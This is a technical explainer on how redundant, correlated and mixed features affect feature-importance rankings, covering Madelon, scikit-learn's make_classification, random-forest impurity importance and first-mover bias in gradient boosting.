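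Suppose a quantity T, with variance 1, determines the label, but no column contains it directly. The table has five readings of T, each with independent error of variance 1. One reading has variance 2, half of it from T, so its R² with T is 0.50. Averaging all five readings leaves the variance from T at 1 but reduces the error variance to 0.2, so the average's R² with T is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83.

Guyon and Elisseeff state the general rule that averaging n independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √n. They conclude that such variables "are not truly redundant", since each contains a separate error that helps cancel the others. The average itself is exactly redundant once all five readings are in the table, but it should still rank above each of them because it is closer to the quantity that determines the label.

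The Σ formula gives the same result. Any two readings correlate at 0.5, so each gets (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variance that the five explain together. The five explain 0.83, and 60% of that is 0.50.

Averaging only removes errors that differ between readings. If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the readings come from one badly calibrated instrument, the average of five has an R² of 0.63, and averaging infinitely many would only raise it to 0.67.

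Gene-expression data contain a lot of this kind of noise. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* describes an analysis that ranked genes by how well each one predicted tumour grade, reversed the values of genes with a negative association, and averaged more and more genes from the top of the ranking. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random case from one class scores higher than a random case from the other. The averages had considerably higher AUC than the best single genes, and their AUC stabilised as more genes were added.

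Averaging works when the columns share a signal that matters for the label. *Transcriptome analysis of cattle muscle identifies potential markers for skeletal muscle growth* reports averages of two sets of five genes, one associated with cell division and one with the material between cells. In 48 Brahman steers, these averages correlated with growth rate, relative to body weight, at 0.77 and 0.70. Most random sets of genes don't share such a signal as strongly. Among ten million random sets of five genes, fewer than one in 100,000 had a higher correlation.

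### Cancelling a shared disturbance

Subtraction can help even more than averaging. Let S be a signal with variance 1 that determines the label, and D an unrelated disturbance with variance 4. One column is X1 = S + D and the other is X2 = D.

| Feature | What it contains | R² with S |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | S + D | 0.2 |
| X2 | D | 0 |
| X1 − X2 | S | 1.0 |

X1 has a variance of 5, of which S contributes only 1. X2 contains no information about S, but subtracting it from X1 recovers S exactly, so X2 is a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction with a label of −1 or 1. The second feature alone can't classify better than chance, but subtracting it from the first gives the label without error.

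This case also shows why the calculation needs Σ. The best weights are β = (1, −1), and X1's own weights are (1, 0). Without Σ, the angle between them is 45°, which would give X1 half of the explainable variance. With Var(X1) = 5, Var(X2) = 4 and a covariance of 4, the formula gives the correct share, 1/5.

Real disturbance readings contain errors. If X2 is D plus independent noise of variance 1, the difference is S minus that noise, and its R² falls to 0.5, still well above the 0.2 for X1. The difference remains better than X1 as long as the noise in X2 has less variance than D. The colours in Sadeghi and Karami's astronomical data have a similar structure, because the subtraction removes whatever makes an object equally brighter or fainter in both bands.

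Whether to add or subtract two columns depends on how the disturbance enters them, which can't be determined from single-column scores. Guyon and Elisseeff made two variants of their two-class example, with centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each variable had the same distribution in both variants, and only the covariance within each class changed. In the first, the classes spread out mostly along the line joining their centres, and the sum separated them no better than one variable did. In the second, they spread out mostly at right angles to that line, so the two variables' errors nearly cancelled when added and the sum separated the classes almost perfectly.

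### When redundant features should not lead

A mixture is less likely to explain more of the label than every source does when one source dominates. With only two independent sources, R explains more of the variance than X1 only if X1's weight in the label is less than 2.41 times X2's. If the label is 3X1 + X2 + ε, X1 explains 90% of the explainable variance and R explains 80%. With five sources and label weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first source explains 69%. One random mixture explains more than that with probability 0.04, and at least one of 15 does so with probability 0.46, compared with 0.999 when the weights were equal. If only one source affects the label, no mixture can explain more than that source.

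A mixture's strength also depends on the signs of its weights. For the label X1 + X2 + ε, a mixture is stronger than both sources only if its weights have the same sign. For example, 2X1 − X2 explains only 10% of the explainable variance, although it contains a large amount of X1. If a redundant feature like this were at the top of a marginal ranking for the running example, that would be a reason to suspect the method or the sample.

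Independent noise lowers a mixture's share of the explainable variance to cos²θ/(1 + s), where s is the noise variance divided by the variance of the mixture without noise. R' has s = 0.25, so its share is 80%. At s = 1, its share would equal those of X1 and X2. A mixture of more sources can tolerate more noise and still rank first. With five equally weighted sources, a perfectly aligned mixture has a larger share than each source until s reaches 4. Having many random mixtures also compensates for noise. Even at s = 1, at least one of 15 random mixtures has a larger share than each of five equally weighted sources with probability 0.95.

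Suppose the label is a pure interaction, Y = X1X2 + ε, where X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables. Each source then has zero marginal importance, as in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's pure-interaction simulations. Every linear mixture of the two also has zero correlation with Y, so if features are ranked by linear correlation, the order of R, X1 and X2 is due to chance.

A flexible model can still use R here. If R is far from zero in either direction, X1 and X2 probably have the same sign, so their product is probably positive. In this way, R alone explains half of the explainable variance. The corner example in Guyon and Elisseeff works similarly. It is a noisy version of the example with two fair coins, where the label is 1 when the coins differ. The sum of its two variables is near 1 for that class and near 0 or 2 for the other.

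That advantage shrinks quickly as interactions involve more sources. For a product of m independent standard normal sources, the best linear mixture explains m!/mᵐ of the explainable variance, which is 50% for two sources, 22% for three and 4% for five. Random mixtures explain less: if there are five sources and the label depends on the product of two of them, an isotropic mixture explains 6% on average.

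An interaction can also reverse a Shapley ranking. With the additive label, R' scored 0.756 and led X1 and X2, which scored 0.622 each. If the label is X1X2 + ε and the features stay the same, R' scores 0.329 and the two sources score 0.336 each. R' contains only a noisy sum, while the label depends on the two separate values, so R' cannot replace all the information that the sources provide together. The sources lead by only 0.007, and an exactly redundant R would still come first, with 0.5 against 0.25 for each source.

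## Building synthetic data with a known answer

The calculations so far started from a formula for the label. Many tables people use to test importance methods have no such formula. Their generator (the program that produces them) chooses each row's label first and then draws features that depend on it, so working out the correct ranking takes some effort.

### Madelon

Madelon is an artificial data set from a feature-selection challenge at the 2003 NIPS machine-learning conference. In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues write that they built it to show how hard it is to select features when none is informative by itself. The rows form 32 clusters, one on each corner of a five-dimensional hypercube, and each class gets 16 corners at random. The five coordinates are the informative features.

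The data page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008), lists the other columns as 480 probes and 15 linear combinations of these five. *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) describes five of the 15 as new random mixtures and the other ten as copies of columns picked at random from the five informative features and the five mixtures. A copy is also a linear combination, so both descriptions are correct. On average, half of the copies repeat an informative feature, so about ten of the 20 useful columns contain the values of an informative feature.

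Labelling the corners at random makes each feature a weak predictor of the label on its own. If the coordinates and labels are coded as −1 or +1 and the classes are equal in size, any labelling of the 32 corners is a weighted sum of 31 terms: the five coordinates, ten products of two coordinates, ten of three, five of four, and one of all five. The squared weights add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/31 across random labellings. The five coordinates therefore account for 5/31 of the label's variance on average, or 16%, and interactions account for the other 84%. One informative feature accounts for about 3%, or closer to 2% after allowing for the scatter of rows around their corners.

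Guyon's baseline results fit this. A simple linear classifier had a test error of 41%, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the five informative features, and copied the majority label of the three most similar training rows, had an error of 10%.

The organisers of the NIPS 2003 challenge ranked Madelon entries by error, broke ties by the number of features and then by the share of probes, and counted all 20 useful columns as real, so the ranking did not test whether a method could tell informative features from redundant ones. *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, lists a winning Madelon entry with 8 features and an error of 7.2%. Another entry used 24 features, 4 of them probes, and had an error of 6.6%. The scoring penalised neither entry for choosing a redundant feature over the informative features it combines, except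 through the total number of features.

Guyon's report also gives a small example with four clusters on the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners share a class. Neither informative feature separates the classes alone, but one of the two redundant columns, which are mixtures of the informative features, "alone separates the data pretty well", for the same reason as in the corner example above.

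### How make_classification works

The scikit-learn function *make_classification* is adapted from Guyon's program. The steps below, where k is the number of informative features, follow *_samples_generator.py* in scikit-learn 1.8. Version 0.20.2 of the file (Thirion, Varoquaux and colleagues) already had the same steps, and they were still in the development code in March 2026, less than three months before the release of version 1.9.0 (scikit-learn, 2026).

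1. The function picks a different corner of a k-dimensional hypercube for each cluster. Every coordinate of a corner is −c or +c, where c is the *class_sep* setting, 1 by default.
2. It gives the clusters to the classes in turn. A row's label depends only on its cluster.
3. It draws k independent standard normal values for each row.
4. It multiplies the rows of each cluster by a k × k matrix A with entries uniform on (−1, 1), then adds the coordinates of the cluster's corner. Each cluster has its own A, so the features correlate differently in different clusters.
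5. It makes the redundant columns by multiplying the informative columns by a matrix B, also with entries uniform on (−1, 1). It adds no noise.
6. If the user wants repeated columns, it copies randomly chosen informative and redundant ones.
7. It fills the remaining columns with standard normal noise.
8. It selects each row with probability *flip_y*, 0.01 by default, and gives it a random label. With two classes, half of these rows get their old label back, so only about 0.5% of labels change.
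9. It can shift and rescale the columns, but by default it does neither.
10. It shuffles the rows and the columns.

After the last step, the user can't tell which column is which. Since version 1.7, setting *return_X_y=False* makes the function also return a list that marks each column as informative, redundant, repeated or random. The older solution is *shuffle=False*, which leaves the columns in that order. It also leaves the rows sorted by cluster, so the user has to shuffle them before splitting them into training and test sets.

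### What these steps do to a ranking

Suppose there are five informative features and two classes, with one cluster per class. The class centres are then two different corners of a hypercube with 32 corners. For any given feature, 16 of the 31 possible second corners have the opposite sign, so the feature's centre differs between the classes with probability 16/31, or 52%. Otherwise the centre is the same in both classes. All five centres differ in only one of the 31 cases, so 97% of such data sets contain at least one "informative" feature with the same mean in both classes.

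Mixtures almost never have the same mean in both classes. If only the second and fourth coordinates differ, each by 2, a mixture's centres differ by 2(b2 + b4) or 2(b2 − b4), depending on the signs. Because the weights b2 and b4 are random, neither is exactly zero. A ranking by difference in class means would therefore put two or three of the five informative features among the probes, while every mixture would have some difference. More clusters make exact ties less common, but an informative feature still has a 28% chance of having the same mean in both classes in Madelon, compared with 37% with two clusters per class.

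An informative feature with equal means can still help a model. When k = 5, its variance within a cluster averages 1.67, with a standard deviation of 0.67 across clusters, so its spread usually differs between the classes. It also shares noise with the other features, because A mixes them, so it can act as a suppressor. It is reasonable to call such a feature informative, but a method that ranks it low may be measuring marginal importance correctly.

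Scale is another problem, because the function doesn't rescale the redundant columns. With k informative features, the expected variance of a redundant column is k/3 times the average variance of the informative ones. That ratio is 0.67 for the default k = 2, 1.67 for k = 5 and 3.33 for k = 10. With k = 5 and one cluster per class, the average variances are about 1 for a probe, 2.2 for an informative feature and 3.6 for a redundant one. Any method that responds to scale can therefore partly sort the columns by role without using the label. Penalised linear models are one example, because a column with a large variance needs only a small weight. Standardising every column removes these differences in variance.

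The label determines the cluster centres, and the features are generated from those centres. Changing a feature afterwards would not change the label, so every column, including the informative ones, has zero causal importance. There is also no list of true coefficients to compare a ranking with. The best predictor depends on the corners and on every cluster's A, and the function returns neither. Guyon's original program returned both, along with B.

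The assignment of class centres also matters when recreating Madelon with this function. Guyon's program shuffles the 32 corners before assigning them to the classes, whereas the scikit-learn code guarantees only that the corners are distinct. When the clusters fill every corner, the labels depend only on the order in which the code generates the corners. If that were counting order, the class would be the sign of the last informative feature and would not depend on any interactions between features.

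### Why the data can't identify the original five

Suppose a table has five informative columns and 15 exact mixtures, with no copies. Write the informative columns as a matrix X with five columns. The 20 useful columns together are

Z = X·[I B],

where I is the 5 × 5 identity matrix and B contains the mixing weights. Now pick any five of the 20 columns and call them Z_S. They equal X·C, where C is the matching 5 × 5 block of [I B]. If C is invertible, then X = Z_S·C⁻¹, and so

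Z = Z_S·C⁻¹·[I B].

This equation has the same form as the first, with Z_S replacing the informative features and new weights. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, C is invertible with probability 1, so all 15,504 possible sets of five columns work. Madelon has only ten distinct useful columns, apart from slight noise and rounding, which still leaves 252 sets.

Each of these sets determines X, so each predicts the label exactly as well as the original five. Therefore, no definition of importance based on predictive value can single out the original set, even with more data.

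The geometry of Madelon's clusters still distinguishes the original features from their mixtures. The 32 cluster centres take only two values along an original feature but up to 32 along a mixture, so someone who estimated all the centres could find the original five. Importance methods don't test for this difference, but it helps some models. A decision tree can isolate any cluster with five splits, one through the middle of each original feature, while splits on mixtures cut across the clusters. If a tree model ranks the original five first on Madelon, the clusters' alignment with those features may be the reason, and the result may not carry over to data without a hypercube.

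With one cluster per class, there is less to distinguish original features from mixtures. The class centres differ by exactly 0 or 2c along an original feature and by an arbitrary amount along a mixture. Setting *hypercube=False* multiplies the corner coordinates by random factors, which removes even the exact zeros.

If a test counts it as an error when a method ranks a mixture above a source, its answer key depends on which columns the program created first. The running example can be used to check a key, because its table has the same distribution whether the program creates X1 and X2 first or R first. If the key changes between the two versions, it contains information that no method could learn from the table.

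### Designs that avoid the problem

The simplest repair is to add independent noise to each redundant column. The sources are then the only smallest set that contains all the available information about the label, provided the label depends on each of them. The noise can't be too small, though. In the running example, if δ has variance s, the conditional importance of X1 is s/(0.5 + s). That is 0.33 at s = 0.25, but only 0.02 at s = 0.01, which is hard to detect when the label contains noise of variance 0.5. Guyon's program added a little noise to the features, but only after multiplying most columns by a large factor, so Madelon's redundancy is exact for practical purposes.

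Another repair is to keep some informative features out of the mixtures. The feature-selection library fastcan does this in fastcan's *Performance on redundant features*. Its example has 1,000 rows and ten columns:

- four informative features that also go into the mixtures
- three informative features that don't
- two exact mixtures of the first four
- one useless column

The label is a weighted sum of all seven informative features, and each method has to select seven columns. A correct selection contains the three separate features and any four of the six connected columns. This is the right way to score exact redundancy because any four of those six columns determine the other two.

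The developers note that the task would be much easier if all seven informative features went into the mixtures. Any seven of the nine useful columns would then be correct, so a method could go wrong only by picking the useless one. In their design, a method that takes all six connected columns has room for only one of the three separate features and misses two. Over ten random data sets, fastcan's own selector missed none. The design tests whether a selected set is complete, but not whether a ranking puts the connected columns in the right order.

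Making the redundant column a nonlinear function of X1 and X2 doesn't always leave these sources with unique information. If the column is exp(X1 + X2), its logarithm gives the sum, so X1 and the column still determine X2. If it is |X1 + X2|, the sign of the sum is lost, and X1 and the column together leave two possible values for X2. The sources then keep some unique information even without noise.

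Adding nonlinear columns can also make the answer depend on the model. The marketing benchmark *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* built its 20 nonlinear columns by applying random smooth functions to random mixtures. On the top ten features chosen by one of the selection methods, a random forest had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.756 on all 70. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.737 on the same ten features and 0.746 on all 70. The suggested explanation is that the nonlinear columns let the linear model fit curved relationships it could not fit on its own. An answer key that gives those columns zero importance would suit the random forest but not the logistic regression.

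In that benchmark, each linear mixture combines between one and ten informative features, with each number equally likely, so about one in ten mixtures is just a rescaled copy of a single feature.

The last option is to compute the label from the features. scikit-learn's *Generated datasets* describes several functions that do this. *make_regression* adds up the informative features with random weights between 0 and 100, and can return the weights. *make_friedman1* uses polynomial and sine terms. Neither adds redundant columns, so the user has to append them.

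A formula for the label makes it possible to calculate exact importance values, but it doesn't solve the identification problem, since the running example had two equally correct formulas for Y. A good test also needs noise in the redundant columns to address that problem.

### A recommended set-up

A small extension of the running example combines these repairs. Draw three independent standard normal features and compute

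Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + ε, with Var(ε) = 0.5.

X1 and X2 go into the redundant column, and X3 stays out of it. Then make three versions of the table from the same rows, which differ in a single column:

- R' = (X1 + X2)/√2 + δ, with Var(δ) = 0.25, as before
- D' = (X1 − X2)/√2 + δ, which has the opposite sign on X2
- a shuffled copy of R', which has the same distribution of values as R' but no relation to anything else

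Each version also includes several standard normal probes. X3 is independent of everything else, so it adds 1 to v regardless of the order in which features enter. The other scores come from the method used in the earlier tables. Each cell lists marginal, Shapley and conditional importance, in that order.

| Extra column | Its own scores | X1 and X2, each | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R' | 1.6, 0.756, 0 | 1, 0.622, 0.333 | 1, 1, 1 |
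| D' | 0, 0.222, 0 | 1, 0.889, 0.333 | 1, 1, 1 |
| shuffled R' | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first version separates the three targets because R' ranks first under marginal importance, second behind X3 under Shapley importance, and level with the probes under conditional importance. X3 makes the difference visible because it has the same weight in the formula as X1 and X2 but shares its information with no other column.

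D' is the most useful control. It has the same variance as R', correlates equally strongly with X1 and X2, and is just as redundant, but the signal cancels out of it. If R' leads a ranking and D' falls below X1, inherited signal is a good explanation for the lead. If D' also ranks above X1, inherited signal can't explain D's position, because X1 carries more signal than D' under all three targets. The shuffled column shows the effect of simply adding another column with those values.

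A few precautions make the comparison fair.

- Standardise every column, so that scale doesn't reveal its role.
- Compare the model's R² on new rows with the best possible value, 3/3.5 or 86%. A model far below that has not learned the formula, and its importance scores may differ from the table for that reason alone.
- Use enough rows. A correlation estimated from n rows has a random error of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 rows and 0.01 for 10,000.
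- Repeat everything with new random numbers, because X1 and X2 should tie and a single run will always put one of them ahead.
- Run the whole procedure once with shuffled labels. Any column that still scores consistently above the others gets its credit from the method.
- Save the weights, the noise variances and the random seeds along with the data.

A classification test can use a label that is 1 when Y is above zero. Because all the variables are normal, each v(S) becomes arcsin(v(S)/3.5)/(2π). This changes the scores but preserves every ranking in the table.

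Someone who needs *make_classification* for comparison with earlier work can still use it with a few changes. They can add noise to each redundant column, with perhaps a quarter of that column's variance, and then standardise the table. Printing the class means of the informative features for each data set shows which features have equal means in both classes, so that a method isn't penalised for ranking those features low. They would also need to generate many data sets, because a new seed changes the corners, the correlations and the mixing weights together.

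## Reading impurity and gain rankings from tree models

A decision tree splits the rows of a table in two, then splits each part again, always by comparing one feature with a threshold. CART, the usual algorithm for growing one, tries every threshold on every available feature and keeps the split that lowers the label's variance most. It doesn't look ahead. Impurity importance adds up these reductions. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, writes the importance of feature j as

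Σ p(A) · [Var(Y in A) − average Var(Y in the two parts of A)],

where the sum covers every node A that splits on j, p(A) is the share of rows that reach A, and the average weights each part by its number of rows. A random forest averages this over its trees. Gradient boosting, which grows trees one after another, has a similar score called gain, although the "gain" setting in the XGBoost library gives the average per split and not the total.

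Scornet proves that the importances in one tree add up to the variance the tree explains, so in the running example the features share 2 units of variance. If the features are independent and don't interact, each one's importance approaches the variance of its own term in the formula. With only X1 and X2 in the table, each would therefore score 1 on a large data set. This matches its marginal, conditional and Shapley importance, but these values no longer all agree once R is added.

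### How R takes the first split and the rest

Splitting a normal variable at its median captures 2/π, or 64%, of the variance that the variable explains. At the root, a split on R reduces Y's variance by 1.273, while a split on X1 or X2 reduces it by 0.637, so the tree splits on R first.

Among the rows with R above zero, the best second split on R reduces impurity by another 0.49, while the best split on X1 reduces it by 0.13. If the tree has unlimited rows and can always choose among all the features, it splits on R at every node, because R puts the rows in order of their expected label and no other way of dividing them into two groups reduces impurity more than a threshold on that order. R therefore gets credit for all 2 units, and the sources X1 and X2 get none.

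R' does almost as well. It removes 1.019 units at the root, and the tree splits on it again at the next two levels, bringing its total to more than 1.5 of the 2 units. That is close to its marginal importance of 1.6, about twice its Shapley importance of 0.756, and far above its conditional importance of 0. The tree has to split on X1 and X2 to remove the 0.4 units that R' can't. But among rows with nearly the same R', X1 and X2 have a correlation of −0.67, so if one is high the other is probably low, and a single split on X1 removes only 0.04. Scornet notes that splitting generally favours positively correlated features over independent ones, and independent ones over negatively correlated ones.

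### One split instead of a staircase

A tree also needs far fewer splits when it can use R. The table compares a tree that uses only R with one that approximates the sum by dividing X1 and X2 into equally many intervals.

| Share of the explainable variance | Leaves needed with R | Leaves needed with X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2 | 4 |
| 88% | 4 | 16 |
| 97% | 8 | 64 |

With five equally weighted sources, a tree needs 1,024 leaves to reach 88% this way, but still only 4 if it splits on a column containing their sum. More leaves require more data, because the tree has to estimate the average label in each one. *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves that the error from estimating these averages grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

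They also show how bad the problem gets. If the label is a sum of smooth functions of s independent features, a tree's error can't fall faster than n^(−2/(s+2)) as the number of rows n grows. For one feature, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many rows. For five features it takes about 3,200 times as many. It would be natural to blame CART's short-sightedness, but the bound holds even for a tree whose splits someone chose with full knowledge of the true function. The cause is that each leaf predicts from its own rows only, so it learns nothing from the same trend in other leaves. (The proof assumes that one sample determines the splits and another the leaf averages.)

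So R helps a tree predict from limited data, but given enough rows, a tree without R would predict just as well. A linear model can add X1 and X2 by itself, so it gains nothing from R even with few rows. Differences, such as the colours in the astronomical data, help trees in the same way as sums.

Mixtures can also gain importance that reflects no real signal. Scornet notes that impurity importance is known to be biased towards features with many distinct values, because they give the algorithm more thresholds to try and so more chances to fit noise. A yes/no column has one possible threshold, whereas a weighted sum of five such columns can have 31. Growing trees until every leaf holds a single row makes the bias worse, since the last splits only fit noise. Scornet warns against computing impurity importance from such trees.

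### What forest settings do to the ranking

A random forest grows each tree on a resampled set of rows (bagging) and lets each split choose from a random subset of the features. The mtry setting controls the size of that subset, which defaults to a third of the features in regression. mtry has a large effect on R's lead in the importance ranking, and this effect is easiest to see in a forest of one-split trees on X1, X2 and R.

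| mtry | Trees with R at the root | Importance of R | Importance of X1 and X2, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one third | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 2 | two thirds | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 3 | all | 1.27 | 0 |

The data are the same in each row, but the ratio of R's importance to X1's rises from 2:1 to 8:1, and then X1 gets no importance at all. Deeper trees behave similarly. At mtry = 1, the results are also linked to Shapley importance. If one split used up all the information in a feature, each tree would add the features in random order, and the average reduction would be exactly the Shapley importance, which is 1 for R and 0.5 for each source. Continuous features need many splits, so a real forest only roughly follows this.

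Bagging matters less for R, because resampling the rows won't overturn a twofold difference in variance removed, but it matters a lot for near-ties. Scornet analyses a label X1 + X2 + noise in which the two features are interchangeable and positively correlated. When the correlation is 0.75, X1 gets 93% of the pair's credit in one valid tree and 7% in another equally valid tree, so only the pair's total is well defined. Scornet advises averaging over many shallow trees and not trusting the importances from one.

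A quick check for redundancy is to compare feature importances at a low and a high mtry. A feature whose score changes a lot probably shares its information with other columns. In the recommended synthetic set-up, X3 is independent of everything else, so its importance stays near 1 at any mtry once the trees are deep enough.

### Do forests favour correlated features?

Two groups of researchers gave apparently opposite answers. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a linear label with twelve features of variance 1. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the other eight were independent. Calculating the explained variance from the coefficients helps explain their results.

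| Feature | Coefficient | Variance of Y explained alone | Variance lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 (correlated) | 5 | 67% | 1.7% |
| x3 (correlated) | 2 | 64% | 0.3% |
| x4 (correlated) | 0 | 62% | 0% |
| x5, x6 (independent) | −5 | 13% | 13% |
| x7 (independent) | −2 | 2% | 2% |
| x8 to x12 (independent) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When several features were available, the trees split first on x3 and x4 less often than on x1 and x2 but more often than on x5 and x6, although x4 has no effect of its own. Across all splits, the correlated features lost most of their advantage, but the trees still used x3 and x4 more often than x7 and x8. Strobl and colleagues attribute this to the tree's search, which evaluates one feature at a time, given only the splits above it in the same branch. They kept that search because finding the best whole tree is feasible only for small problems, and instead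 changed how permutation importance shuffles a column.

Nicodemus and Malley reported in 2009 that forests prefer uncorrelated features. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues tested this further in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010). They reran the twelve-feature model with 2,000 rows, 500 repetitions and 5,000 trees per forest, using two kinds of forest and mtry values of 1, 3 and 8. At mtry 3 and 8, the first split again favoured the correlated features. But over all splits, the trees chose the uncorrelated features x5 and x6 slightly more often than the correlated ones, and this preference grew with mtry.

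Both results make sense given the table. The first split depends on how much a feature explains alone, and x4 explains almost five times as much as x5. After a tree has split on x1, the other three correlated features add little, but no other feature can replace x5. Deep trees contain many more of these late splits than shallow ones, and Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2008 results to their deeper trees. When they set every coefficient to zero, even the first split favoured uncorrelated features, so correlation helps a feature reach the root only if the features it is correlated with affect the outcome.

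However, a first split on x4 removes almost five times as much variance as one on x5, so x5 can have the most splits and still score well below x4 on impurity importance. Nicodemus and colleagues argue that whether x4's high position counts as bias depends on the purpose of the ranking. Neighbouring genetic markers correlate because they are physically close, so a harmless marker that scores high can still lead a geneticist to the right region.

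### Boosting and the first-mover effect

Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the residuals, the part of the label that earlier trees have not yet explained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this favours whichever of several similar features a model happens to use first. Their most direct evidence comes from five features that have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and contribute equally to the label. As a single model grew, one feature received a growing share of the group's credit, measured by average absolute SHAP value. When they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat. Gain is a different measure from SHAP, but both depend on which features the trees split on.

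The algebra behind the effect is less convincing. Caraker and colleagues consider a label equal to A plus noise, and a feature B that has correlation ρ with A. After one step on A, a second step on A gains 1/ρ² times as much as a step on B. But A had the same advantage before the first step, because the label is built from A. They acknowledge that if the label depends equally on A and B, simple linear boosting alternates between them and no concentration builds up. They attribute the effect in real models to thresholds, deeper trees and the random choice of columns.

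In *The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, the same three researchers derive that the first mover gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of another feature in its group, which is 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9 (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). They assume that credit is proportional to the number of splits, and that over T trees the first mover gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others (1 − ρ²) times as many. The ratio follows directly from those split counts, so they tested whether real models produce them by training XGBoost models with 100 trees on 2,000 rows and counting the splits.

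| Tree depth | Ratio at ρ = 0.5 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 | Ratio at ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

The formula's predictions are far too high for strongly correlated features. For one-split trees, replacing ρ² with (2/π)ρ² brings them close to the measurements, because one split captures only 2/π of a feature's variance. Trees of depth 3 showed the least concentration.

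Their evidence that rankings change on retraining is stronger. They trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumours with 30 features. The features worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and their order differed in only 2% of pairs, so correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable.

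The theorem in the title follows from such flips. Suppose one retrained model relies more on A and another relies more on B. A ranking that orders every pair of features and stays the same after retraining must contradict one of the two models. A ranking can avoid this by changing with the model or by allowing ties.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 data sets (68%), there was at least one such pair that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, but data sets with more features also have many more pairs. A data set counts even if its only unstable pair is near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% is not the share of data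 sets in which the top feature changes. The models also used random subsets of rows and columns. Without this subsampling, XGBoost gives the same ranking for every seed, though training on different rows still reverses some pairs.

The remedy is to train several models independently and average their importance scores. In simulated data with ρ = 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced flips within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. The perimeter and area pair still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate was zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so that rate probably comes from a single average. This pair needs about 120 models, according to Caraker and colleagues' own formula.

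Changing only the seed gives most of the benefit. In the first-mover paper, retraining with different seeds gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.977 between repeated runs at ρ = 0.9, the same as a more elaborate procedure that also varied the models' settings. The usual practice of explaining the best single model gave 0.958, and one large model of about 15,000 trees gave 0.938. The large model's result is weaker evidence for the first-mover effect than it looks, because that model also predicted worst and had the least stable rankings when the features were uncorrelated.

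The first-mover effect decides the order of near-equal features, such as X1 and X2 or two noisy copies of R, but it doesn't explain why R ranks above X1. R is chosen for the first split in practically every run because it removes twice as much variance as X1, so averaging leaves it on top. Averaging can also slightly increase a proxy's share of the credit. In a test where two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the label, the feature with no effect got 6.8% of the credit from the best single model, 7.4% after averaging over seeds and 8.9% with the elaborate procedure.

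### Features outside the formula that rank first

The simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest case where an impurity ranking fails as a list of the features in the label's formula. Three correlated features outside the formula ranked above both real inputs. All the variables are normal, and each of the three features correlates equally with X1 and X2, so each is a version of R', equal to 0.53(X1 + X2) plus independent noise. The calculations from the earlier sections show which targets the forest got wrong, out of 3 units of explainable variance.

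| Target | X1 and X2, each | Each outside feature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| Shapley | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Conditional | 0.044 | 0 |

The forest's ranking is correct under two of the three targets. It is an artefact only if the ranking is supposed to show conditional importance or which features are in the formula. Even then, the real inputs, X1 and X2, lead by just 0.044 units, because the three features outside the formula together explain 98% of what X1 and X2 explain.

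Fröhlich and colleagues do want the formula. Their correction, local sample weighting, changes how the forest chooses splits. Before evaluating splits on a feature at a node, the algorithm reweights the rows so that the feature becomes independent of the others. Each row's weight is the probability of the feature's value divided by the probability of that value given the other features. Causal inference uses the same kind of weighting to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

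In one of their examples, X1 and X2 are yes/no features that agree in 80% of rows, and the label equals X1. The average label is 0.2 when X2 = 0 and 0.8 when X2 = 1, so X2 looks useful. Rows where the two features agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rows where they disagree get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average label is then 0.5 for both values of X2, so a split on X2 gives no gain, while a split on X1 still separates the labels perfectly.

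Large weights on a few rare rows make the estimates noisy. In this example, the weighted data provide only as much information as 64% of the original number of rows would without weights. The method therefore caps the weights to keep this effective sample size above a chosen minimum, which was 25% in the main simulations. A lower minimum separates the features better but reduces predictive accuracy to some extent.

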